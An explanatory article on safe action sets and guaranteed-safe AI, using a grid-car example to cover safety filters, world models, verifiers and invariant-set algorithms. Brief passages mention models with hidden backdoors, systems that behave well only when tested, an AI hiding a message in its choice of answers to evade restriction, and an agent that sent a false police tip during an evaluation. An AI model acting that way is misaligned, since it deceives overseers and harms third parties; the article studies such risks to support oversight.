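# Safe action sets for AI systems: can they be specified and computed?

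## What a safe action set is

A safe action set is the set of actions that an automated system can take in its present situation and still be able to avoid harm afterwards. Control engineers use the idea for machines such as robots, drones and cars. Usually, a separate component checks whether each command is in the set before the machine carries it out, and replaces any command that is not. Researchers now apply the same scheme to AI systems that learn their behaviour from data, including agents built on language models, which can make purchases, write software or advise a driver. One advantage is that developers can treat safety and skill as separate problems. If the set is available and correct, and the system can execute only actions in it, developers can train the system for its task alone. Flaws in what it has learned may then make it slow or useless, but not unsafe.

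### Agents, states and failures

An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a driving program, the controller of an insulin pump, or a language model with access to a bank account. A *state* is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, detailed enough to predict what could happen next. A car's state must include its speed as well as its position, because a parked car and a speeding car at the same spot can have very different futures. An *action* is anything the agent can choose at each step, such as a steering angle, a dose, or a call to a piece of software. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state.

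A *world model* describes how actions change the world. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it in a general form, with the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a disturbance. The disturbance represents everything the model cannot predict. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, include wind, motor wear and modelling error. Because of the disturbance, the same action in the same state may lead to different next states.

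The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, such as a car off the highway or a drone falling out of the sky. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. For a shopping assistant that has to leave its user enough to live on, the paper's failure set contains every bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. The set consists of outcomes in the world, not the wording of the assistant's messages.

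A *safety specification* defines the failure set or, in a weaker version, an acceptable probability of reaching it. Hsu and colleagues think the weaker version suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car, because a vacuum cleaner's occasional bumps are tolerable, while the most dangerous traffic situations are rare and a statistical assessment can miss them. Who decides what counts as harmful is a separate and harder question.

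### A car and a wall

For example, a car drives along a row of cells with a wall at the end. Its state consists of *d*, the number of free cells between the car and the wall, and *v*, its speed, which is a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step, a program raises or lowers the speed by 1, or leaves it unchanged, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if it has to move more than *d* cells. A car that is stopped at *d* = 0 is next to the wall but has not crashed.

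Suppose *d* = 3 and *v* = 2. The new speed can be 1, 2 or 3.

| New speed | State after the move | Hardest braking from there | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* = 2, *v* = 1 | Stops at once with two cells to spare | Yes |
| 2 | *d* = 1, *v* = 2 | Slows to 1, uses the last cell, then stops | Yes |
| 3 | *d* = 0, *v* = 3 | Slows only to 2 and hits the wall | No |

None of the three moves causes an immediate crash. However, the third leaves the car beside the wall at speed 3. The car can slow by only one unit per step, so its next move must be at least two cells, and there are no cells left before the wall. The program could have avoided the crash before this move but can't afterward. A safe action can therefore be defined as one that does no harm now or as one that keeps harm avoidable, and an agent that has to act again on the next step needs the second definition.

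*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes this gap as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In one of its hypothetical examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot recommends putting a bowl in the microwave. The text itself is harmless, but the child may pick a metal bowl. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl would prevent this. A filter that inspects only the text of each answer applies the first definition, so it would miss the danger.

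*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) uses two terms for this distinction. *Fail states* are those the agent has to avoid, and *unsafe states* are those from which no policy can guarantee avoiding a fail state. When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, an agent in an unsafe state may still avoid failure by luck. The grid car's moves have no uncertainty, so from an unsafe state it always ends up in a fail state.

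### From safe states to safe actions

The second definition needs a precise sense of "avoidable". A *safe state set* is a set of states that contains no failure states and in which the agent always has some action that keeps it inside the set, whatever the disturbance. Control theorists call the second property controlled invariance. Because of it, checking one step from each state is enough to show that an agent that starts inside the set can stay inside forever, since each step leaves it in a state from which it can stay inside for another.

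Small safe state sets are easy to find. The states in which the grid car is stationary form one, because the car can stay stationary. Hsu and colleagues give the similar example of a robot that avoids collisions by never moving, which may not satisfy some customers. A designer wants the *maximal safe set*, the largest safe state set, which contains every state from which the agent can still avoid failure for ever. For the grid car, this set can be calculated from the stopping distance. Braking as hard as possible from speed *v*, the car covers (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 0 cells before it stops, so it needs no free cells at speeds 0 and 1, one at speed 2 and three at speed 3. More complex systems usually need an algorithm.

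The safe action set follows directly. Write S for the safe state set, and Next(*s*, *a*) for the set of all states that could follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Then

Safe(*s*) = { *a* : Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ S }

or, in words, an action is safe at *s* if every possible successor lies in S. This is in substance the definition of Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who add as an explicit assumption that from any state in S some sequence of actions stays in S. The assumption matters a good deal. If S were simply every state in which the car has not yet crashed, the formula would admit new speed 3 at *d* = 3, *v* = 2, and the first definition would be back under the name of the second.

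The word "every" also matters because one unsafe successor is enough to exclude an action. Suppose a patch of ice might carry the car one cell further than intended on the next move. New speed 2 then has two possible successors, *d* = 1 and *d* = 0, both at speed 2. The car cannot stop in time from *d* = 0, so new speed 2 is no longer in the safe action set, however unlikely the skid, and only new speed 1 remains.

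Uncertainty about the current state works the same way as uncertainty about the next state. *SafeCommit* (2026) applies this to software agents that act on remembered information that may be outdated. The system keeps a set of worlds that are plausible given the evidence and releases an action only if it is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it runs a probe with few side effects to rule out some of those worlds, or it uses a fallback.

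### Sound checks and complete checks

A working system rarely has Safe(*s*) itself, so it uses a check that passes or rejects each proposed action. The check is *sound* if it never passes an unsafe action, and *complete* if it never rejects a safe one. For the grid car, checking only whether the next move causes a crash is complete, because no safe action crashes immediately. It is unsound because it passes new speed 3, which is unsafe even though it doesn't cause a crash on the next move.

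Designers who want guarantees accept the opposite error, which is rejecting some safe actions. Suppose a designer counts a state as safe only if the car could continue for one more step at its present speed and still brake in time. That requires three free cells at speed 2 and six at speed 3. At *d* = 3, *v* = 2, this check passes new speed 1 and rejects new speed 2, although 2 is actually safe. The check is sound but incomplete, and the actions it passes form an *inner approximation* of the safe action set, a smaller set that contains only safe actions but omits some of them.

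*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that give a learning agent hard guarantees in this way, both during and after training. The typical verifier computes a region that contains every state the agent could reach, then checks whether the whole region is safe. If the region is larger than necessary, the verifier rejects some safe actions but does not accept unsafe ones. According to the survey, this holds only if the world model covers everything safety-relevant that the real system can do.

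A sound check can be too incomplete to be useful, as when it rejects every action. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that unless designers specify safety tightly, a verifier may pass only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an urban intersection. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic.

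### Derived sets and written ones

The safe action set described so far is calculated from states. Walter and colleagues call this a *derived* set and contrast it with a *specified* set, which someone writes down directly as a list or a rule about actions. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US regulator's guidance on machines that adjust a patient's treatment automatically, gives a simple example of a specified set: a device that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver oxygen below 21%. The AI company Anthropic gives its Claude models a longer one, made up of seven "hard constraints" that apply whatever Claude's users or their employers instruct. They forbid, for example, serious help towards weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic describes them as boundaries or filters on the space of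 acceptable actions.

A written set is easy to apply, whereas deriving one from the safe states can be intractable, as Walter and colleagues note, even when the safe state set has a simple geometric shape. But a rule about actions has no built-in connection with outcomes. Suppose the grid car follows the rule "never choose a speed above 2". At *d* = 3, *v* = 2, the rule yields exactly the right set. At *d* = 1, *v* = 2, it permits another step at speed 2, which hits the wall, and at *d* = 20 it forbids a speed of 3, which would do no harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its own list can permit harmful actions, since Claude could unknowingly contribute to a global pandemic without violating any constraint. In exchange, the company gets predictability and a property that derived sets lack: refusing to act complies with all the constraints at once, because they only restrict what Claude does.

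### When doing nothing is unsafe

Refusal is not always safe when the safe set is derived from outcomes, even though that property makes it seem so. A *safety filter*, the component that checks proposed actions and replaces unsafe ones, needs a *fallback action* for when it cannot verify that any proposed action is safe. Krasowski and colleagues describe three ways to choose the replacement. The filter can pick a verified action at random, pick the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed, or hand over to a failsafe controller, which is the only feasible choice when there is no time to compute the verified set. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, adds that a filter also needs a fallback in case its own computation fails.

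Doing nothing is also an action, and it has to pass the same safety test as any other. If the grid car is at *d* = 3, *v* = 3, keeping its speed unchanged brings it to the wall at speed 3, so the only safe action is to brake. Pandya and colleagues make this objection to the common guardrails for language models, which respond to danger by blocking the output. They argue that an AI agent can cause an accident by refusing to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

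Too little of a drug can harm a patient under automatic treatment, as can too much, so stopping is not obviously the careful choice when the sensor that guides the device comes loose. The FDA guidance gives the example of a device that alerts the staff and continues the therapy at a preset level. The right fallback depends on the patient, the setting and the clinical routine. Anthropic makes a related point about timing when it compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through.

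A stopped car can still be in the way. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and, in some cases, to ask for confirmation before going on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests piled up and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The company blames the gridlock mainly on the outage itself. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake, flood or fire.

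Waiting at the junction was a reasonable fallback if the failure set contains only collisions, but it may not have been if the set also includes blocking an ambulance. Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, which is a better way to stop. It has since begun to give the cars information about outages so that they hesitate less.

The grid car is an easy case because its failure set takes one line to write, its world model is exact, and we can find its safe states by arithmetic. Schoellig and colleagues observe that in practice engineers may know the model and the constraints only in part, or not at all. An agent that handles money, medicine or software is even less like the grid car. Can anyone state the set of outcomes such an agent must avoid? If so, can an algorithm work out which actions are safe, exactly or at least by a sound approximation? If it can't, what guarantee is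 left?

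## Stating which outcomes are unsafe

Some researchers hope to define failure sets as exact as the grid car's for AI systems that act in the open world, and then to prove that a system stays out of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is the standard statement of this goal.

### World model, specification and verifier

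A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects. Producing that guarantee takes three components: a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The verifier is a program that checks the system against the other two. Outsiders should be able to audit its result, which could be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, for example.

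In the paper's formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the probabilities. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

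The grid car is again at *d* = 3, *v* = 2, and a patch of ice may carry it one cell too far on the next move. Suppose the modellers know only that the chance of a skid is between 0 and 1%, and the specification is the probability that the car never crashes under the worst skid probability in that range. A policy that keeps speed 2 and then brakes as hard as possible scores 0.99, because the car crashes only if it skids. A policy that slows to speed 1 at once scores 1. If the public accepts at most one crash in a thousand such approaches, only the slower policy qualifies.

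Both scores are proved only for the model. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the car may crash even though the proof is correct. A correct proof also gives a cyclist no protection if the specification covers only the wall.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
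|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated attacks that exploit the system's internal states | A sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

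They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier in the top three of eleven grades. They do not ask for a specification to reach the top grade, which would amount to solving ethics.

### The case for demanding proof

The argument starts from the weakness of testing, which can find dangerous behaviour but proves little when it finds none. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone who trains a model can also hide a backdoor in it that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Even a long safe record is good evidence only if conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, unless human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Testing fails altogether if a system can recognise tests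 and behaves well only during them.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers then developed a better theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

The framework does not require proving much about the neural network itself, which would be difficult for a network with billions of parameters. The network can remain a black box as long as the verifier approves each output before it takes effect. The verifier acts as a safety filter that checks a proof instead of doing a calculation. Finding a plan that comes with a proof of safety may be extremely hard, but checking the proof is easy and can be done with a few hundred lines of code.

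The authors also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. With a world model, those beliefs are at least written down, so a regulator can dispute them. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system is safe, then presumably no other method can show it either. This is a good answer to a rival who promises guarantees, but it has less force against someone who only wants to reduce risk, because tests and monitors can do that without certifying that a system is safe.

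### Can the world model be accurate enough?

One of the paper's examples is a machine that assembles DNA to order and must reject any sequence that could help to make a pathogen or a toxin. Critics point out that predicting a sequence's effects exactly would involve simulating a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and that was near the limit of what anyone could do. Data about the starting conditions are also scarce. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which a Google team completed in 2024, fills 1.4 petabytes.

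Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It has to be sound, which means it must include everything that could happen and may include more. An engineer can show that a boiler stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. For a virus, supporters suggest checking whether any of its proteins could help it through the membrane of a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, and this can be shown without simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because an inner approximation usually excludes some safe actions.

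This reply seems right, but the shortcut works only for infection. A sequence that codes for a toxin or a wheat disease causes harm by another route, so someone still has to list the possible routes.

It is harder to set bounds on what people will do than on what proteins will do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable. They propose to let the modelled person do anything within a set of possible behaviours, and to require the verifier to show that an action is safe for every behaviour in the set. In the earlier example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the modelled child may put any bowl in the microwave, the verifier must reject advice to use the microwave. If the child may also do anything at all with a knife or a hot pan, it must reject every recipe. The designer can make the filter useful again by shrinking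 the set, but each exclusion assumes, perhaps wrongly, that real children won't behave that way. Some critics who themselves work on formal methods think that no sound model will be tight enough to be useful outside closed and well-understood domains.

Errors in the model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound on their effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Guaranteeing 99.9% over 1,000 steps requires a model that is wrong at most about once in a million steps.

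One proposed remedy is to guarantee safety only for a fixed period, after which the system must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. During that period, a monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a backup system when they diverge. Supporters add that the proof may then need to cover only the next step or two, since it is enough to show that the backup could still recover. This is true where a good backup exists and problems develop gradually, but the monitor can't prevent harm that is itself the first sign that the model is wrong.

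### Harm without a formal definition

Even with a perfect world model, the verifier would need a specification of which predicted outcomes are bad. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to write. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A measurable proxy, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

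The paper also considers a mixed specification, with logic at the top level and trained neural networks underneath that determine whether a word such as "injured" applies. A proof would then establish only that the network never labels an outcome as an injury, so someone could still get hurt if the network mislabeled an outcome.

Manipulation is particularly hard to specify. Supporters recommend the framework for AI systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, because they could exploit human psychology. Critics ask how anyone would write a specification that rules this out. Supporters propose restricting what the AI can communicate instead of defining manipulation. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer only if it is provably correct and provably the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers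 were acceptable, the AI could hide a ten-bit message in its choice among them, so the designer has to keep the number of acceptable answers small.

This is ingenious, but it works only for problems that have a formal solution. Supporters largely accept this, and prefer to apply the framework to electricity grids and supply chains, where the failure set contains things like blackouts and shortages. They do not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Critics find this unsatisfying because advocates tend to cite general-purpose AI when arguing that the framework is important, but closed domains when arguing that it is feasible. The criticism has some force, since an agent that handles someone's money and takes instructions in plain English is outside those closed domains.

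Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say this decision should ideally come from collective deliberation, and regulators in older industries have thresholds for acceptable risk. This work has hardly begun for AI. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, and the first is the need to define the harms and acceptable risks.

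### Proofs about physical machines

Critics also object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has ever proved that a physical machine will behave well. This objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the model and the specification. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The tool explored every legal input in search of design errors, but it could not rule out a defective transistor, and it did not cover the parachute. The buyer of a certified machine also needs a way to tell whether it is the machine the proof describes.

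Supporters reply by proposing engineering safeguards. A cryptographic signature can tie a proof to a particular device, and hardware can erase its secret keys when someone tampers with it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. They therefore want builders to assemble larger systems from simple verified parts, such as sensors and memory.

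They also point to easier targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In one version of this idea, a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine only has to check the list, so the proof doesn't involve any biology. The safe action set is then defined by the board's list, which makes it easy to verify, but any errors in the list are also errors in the set.

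There is evidence that such limited proofs are useful. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, whose formally verified software components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs covered properties of the helicopter's code, and those properties stopped the attackers even though nobody had proved that the helicopter would not crash.

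### What cheap proofs change

The labour required used to be one of the best arguments against this approach. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described guarantees for even simple properties of software as a very high burden, because they took highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI would do most of the work. AI has since begun to write very large proofs that a computer can check. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib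 communities, 2026). A proof about a controller or an operating system is a different kind of task, and Ammann points out that the effort of verifying software has historically scaled poorly with its size. AI tools could change that, and the labour required is already a weaker objection than it was in 2024.

Proving theorems does not answer the objections about specifications and world models. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis was. A reader who wants to trust the result can check a short statement and the definitions behind it, and leave the rest to the computer. Nobody has a comparable statement for "the agent does not manipulate its user", and proving theorems will not produce one. It also will not correct a world model that assumes the brakes are stronger than they are.

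AI can also help with those tasks by suggesting specifications, criticising them, or finding cases in which two candidates disagree. But no checker exists that rejects a specification for failing to capture what people meant, as a proof checker rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it. Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and wants tools that help people audit them.

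Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, directs Safeguarded AI, the main public attempt to put the framework into practice. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA first set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

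The programme has changed course since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped the selection of a team for the machine-learning part. Every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought the abilities he had meant to pay for would probably arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. The programme's demonstrations now start with cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an open rolling call for such work. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

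ARIA cited the speed of AI progress as its reason for these changes, and Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The changes were not a response to a failed attempt to model the physical world. Still, the new focus on cybersecurity suits the framework's strengths, because the thing to model is mostly a program, which people or machines wrote and can read in full. Some earlier projects on physical applications continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Power grids and medical devices are listed for later work. The programme has therefore done little so far to settle the argument about world models, and it leaves open how to specify harm to a person's mind.

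### Sequences and context

A failure set can be hard to write even when everyone agrees about the harm. An AI office assistant does no harm by reading a confidential file or by emailing a supplier, but if it reads the file and then sends the email, it may leak the contents. The computer scientist Takayuki Osogami argued in a 2025 position paper that regulators should look at the sequences of actions that AI agents carry out autonomously, rather than at the computing power behind them. Osogami also prefers sequences to existing measures of an agent's impact, because those measures rely on observing the state of the environment.

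A designer can express a rule about sequences of events in terms of states by recording past events in the state. Suppose the state has a yes-or-no entry for whether the assistant has read a file. The failure set can then contain every state in which the assistant has read the file and then emailed an outsider. Written policies for an agent's tool calls often work this way. However, each yes-or-no entry doubles the number of states, so thirty entries multiply it by about a billion. The designer also has to know in advance which combinations of events to record.

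Context causes more trouble than order. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In a July 2026 case that Fortune reported in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic judges that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

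Submitting a form is an ordinary action for a web agent, which might do it to book a table or renew a library card. This submission was harmful because the site was real, the tip was false, and detectives might have acted on it. To specify the outcome as unsafe, the state would have to include all three facts, and the agent or its filter would need that information at the time. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the incident, but it would also block most of what people want a web agent to do. A ban on police websites would be narrower, but it would stop an agent from passing on a witness's genuine tip and would not prevent a false report to a hospital. According to its October report, the company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is close to keeping the grid car parked. It is a sensible choice for a test, but a web agent's customers could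 not accept it.

### A whole society as the state

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), Frédéric Berdoz and Roger Wattenhofer model an agent that makes decisions for a whole society. Each citizen assigns a value to the resulting state of society, and a social welfare function combines these values into a single number. The aim is high welfare over time, and no state is forbidden as such.

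They call a policy *probably approximately aligned* if, with high probability, the welfare it achieves falls only slightly short of the best that any policy could achieve. In symbols, for a small shortfall ε and a small probability δ,

W(π, *s*) ≥ max W(π′, *s*) − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where W(π, *s*) is the expected long-run welfare of policy π from state *s*, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Berdoz and Wattenhofer derive a condition under which such policies exist, which depends on having a sufficiently accurate model of how society responds to decisions. They recognise that this is difficult to satisfy in practice, so they also propose a more modest goal, which is to avoid destructive actions. A filter estimates the value of each action that the agent proposes and admits only those above a threshold. In outline,

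Safe(*s*) = { *a* : Q(*s*, *a*) ≥ ω + α }

where Q is the estimated value, ω is the lowest value the society will accept, and α is a margin for error. If the estimates are never wrong by more than α, every admitted action has a true value of at least ω. The filter works around any agent, including a black box.

The rule spares the designer from listing bad outcomes, but the designer still has to make difficult choices when defining the welfare score. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 60, and the estimates are perfect. An action with a 99% chance of 70 and a 1% chance of 0 has an expected value of 69.3, so it passes, even if 0 means the end of the society. Averaging over citizens has a similar effect, since a decision that leaves 99% of them at 70 and reduces the other 1% to 0 also scores 69.3. The designer can give extra weight to the worst off, but how much is a political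 question. Some researchers instead treat harm as a separate, uncertain event whose probability the filter has to bound. The margin α is also a problem, because nobody has measured how far the estimates are off for a country, as engineers can for a drone.

### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

If people can't write the failure set down, a machine might infer it from how they avoid it. In *inverse constraint learning*, the learner is given expert demonstrations and the task the experts were trying to do, and it looks for shortcuts they could have taken but didn't. For example, if a delivery driver in a hurry always goes around a certain field, crossing it is probably forbidden. Typically the learner computes the best policy under its current guess at the constraint, compares the resulting path with the experts' paths, and forbids states that only its own policy visits. It repeats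 this until its path looks like theirs.

The data can leave that reason open. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about the related method of learning a reward function from human behaviour, where most sources of data fail to single out one answer, even in unlimited quantities. Inverse constraint learning also has a more specific limitation. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Mohamad Qadri, Gokul Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the learner recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure set itself. Control theorists call this set of states a *backward reachable tube*.

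The grid car shows why. A good driver never hits the wall, and also never arrives next to it at speed 2 or 3, or has only one or two free cells left at speed 3. In those four states the car has not crashed but can no longer stop in time. The demonstrations contain neither these states nor crashes, so the learner cannot tell them apart and forbids both.

This helps a designer who keeps the same car. The learned constraint already allows for the braking distance, so the states outside it form the maximal safe set, and a filter only has to look one step ahead. But the constraint can be wrong for a different vehicle. If the car gets brakes that reduce its speed by two units per step, three of the four states become safe, though the constraint still forbids them. A lorry that needs twice the original braking distance is in more danger, because at speed 3 it needs six free cells and the constraint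 lets it continue with three. A designer who knew where the wall was could work out the right set for either vehicle, but the learned constraint does not separate the wall from the braking distance in front of it.

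## The largest safe set and how it is computed

A designer who knows the world model and the failure set can compute the safe states instead of learning them from demonstrations. Control engineers have developed several methods for this.

### Control invariance

A set S is *control invariant* if for every state *s* in S there is an action *a* with Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ S. An agent that starts in a safe set with this property can stay inside it.

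The grid car has many safe state sets besides the one in which it is stationary. The states in which its speed is at most 1 form a larger one, since a car at speed 1 can always stop at once. The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant, because each state can keep the action it already had. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) point out in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that this is why there is a single largest one. Merging all the safe state sets gives this maximal safe set, so a designer never has to choose between rival candidates. This no longer holds once some risk of failure is acceptable.

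### The elimination algorithm

Merging all the safe state sets is not a practical recipe, because there may be a huge number of them. The standard algorithm works from the outside instead. It starts with every state that has not failed, deletes the states with no action that is sure to stay inside the set, and repeats this until a round deletes nothing:

S₀ = all states outside the failure set

Sᵢ₊₁ = { *s* ∈ Sᵢ : some action *a* has Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ Sᵢ }

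On the grid car, with states written as (*d*, *v*), it takes three rounds.

| Round | Deleted states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | Even the hardest braking moves the car further than *d* cells |
| 2 | (2, 3) | Braking leads to (0, 2), which is already gone, and speed 3 hits the wall |
| 3 | None | The algorithm stops |

The remaining states are those with *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2, which agrees with the stopping distances. Sᵢ contains the states from which the car can survive at least *i* more moves. The state (2, 3) remains after round one because the car has one legal move left, and is removed in round two because it doesn't have two.

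The algorithm never deletes a state that belongs to the maximal safe set. Each such state has an action that keeps the system within that set, so it cannot be deleted while the other members remain, and no member can be the first to be deleted. When the deletions stop, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system among the remaining states, so the result is control invariant. Since it also contains the maximal safe set, it must equal that set. On a finite model the algorithm must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state.

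The same procedure also handles disturbances. Suppose the whole road is icy, and any move at speed 1 or more may carry the car one cell too far. The car then needs two free cells at speed 2 and five at speed 3, instead of one and three.

### When there are infinitely many states

A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so its model has infinitely many states and the argument that the computation must stop no longer holds. In a simple example, a motor has to keep a beam level. At each step the beam's deviation *x* doubles, and the motor can then shift it by up to 1 in either direction. The beam falls if the deviation exceeds 2.

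The beam is safe if its deviation is at most 1, because a deviation of 1 doubles to 2 and the motor can bring it back to 1. A larger deviation grows whatever the motor does. The elimination algorithm starts with a limit of 2 and lowers it to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, getting arbitrarily close to 1 without ever reaching it.

Stopping early is also unsafe. After three rounds the set still contains a deviation of 1.1, from which the beam goes to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, and then falls. An unfinished run gives an outer approximation, which contains the maximal safe set and some unsafe states. It is good evidence that the states outside it cannot be kept safe, but a filter built on it would be unsound. Rungger and Tabuada note that the set may keep shrinking forever for linear systems with flat-sided limits on states and inputs, one of the most popular settings in control.

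Rungger and Tabuada fix this by requiring a margin: each round keeps a state only if some action moves it to a point at least a distance ρ inside the current set. With ρ = 0.1, the successive limits on the beam's deviation are 2, 1.45, 1.175, 1.04 and 0.97. The computation stops once a round changes the set by no more than ρ, which happens here after four rounds, and they prove that the resulting set is control invariant. It is an inner approximation because it leaves out the deviations between 0.97 and 1, which are also safe.

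For linear systems without disturbances, engineers can also build a safe set outward from a single state known to be safe, here a level beam. They repeatedly add the states from which the motor can reach the current set in one step, which gives limits of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each of these sets is safe, so engineers can stop at any point.

Another way to guarantee that elimination stops is to make the model finite. In *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) divide the states into a grid of cells and record every cell that each action could lead to, allowing for rounding and disturbances. Because this record overestimates the possible outcomes, the result is sound for the original system.

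One of their test cases is cruise control, where the state consists of the gap to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars. A larger gap is never less safe, so the computer only has to store the smallest safe gap for each pair of speeds. (The grid car's whole safe set can likewise be stored as four numbers, 0, 0, 1 and 3.) Using this shortcut, Sonmez and colleagues computed safe sets on three-dimensional grids of a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to redo the calculation while a car is driving. The shortcut depends on this ordering, which many systems lack.

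### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

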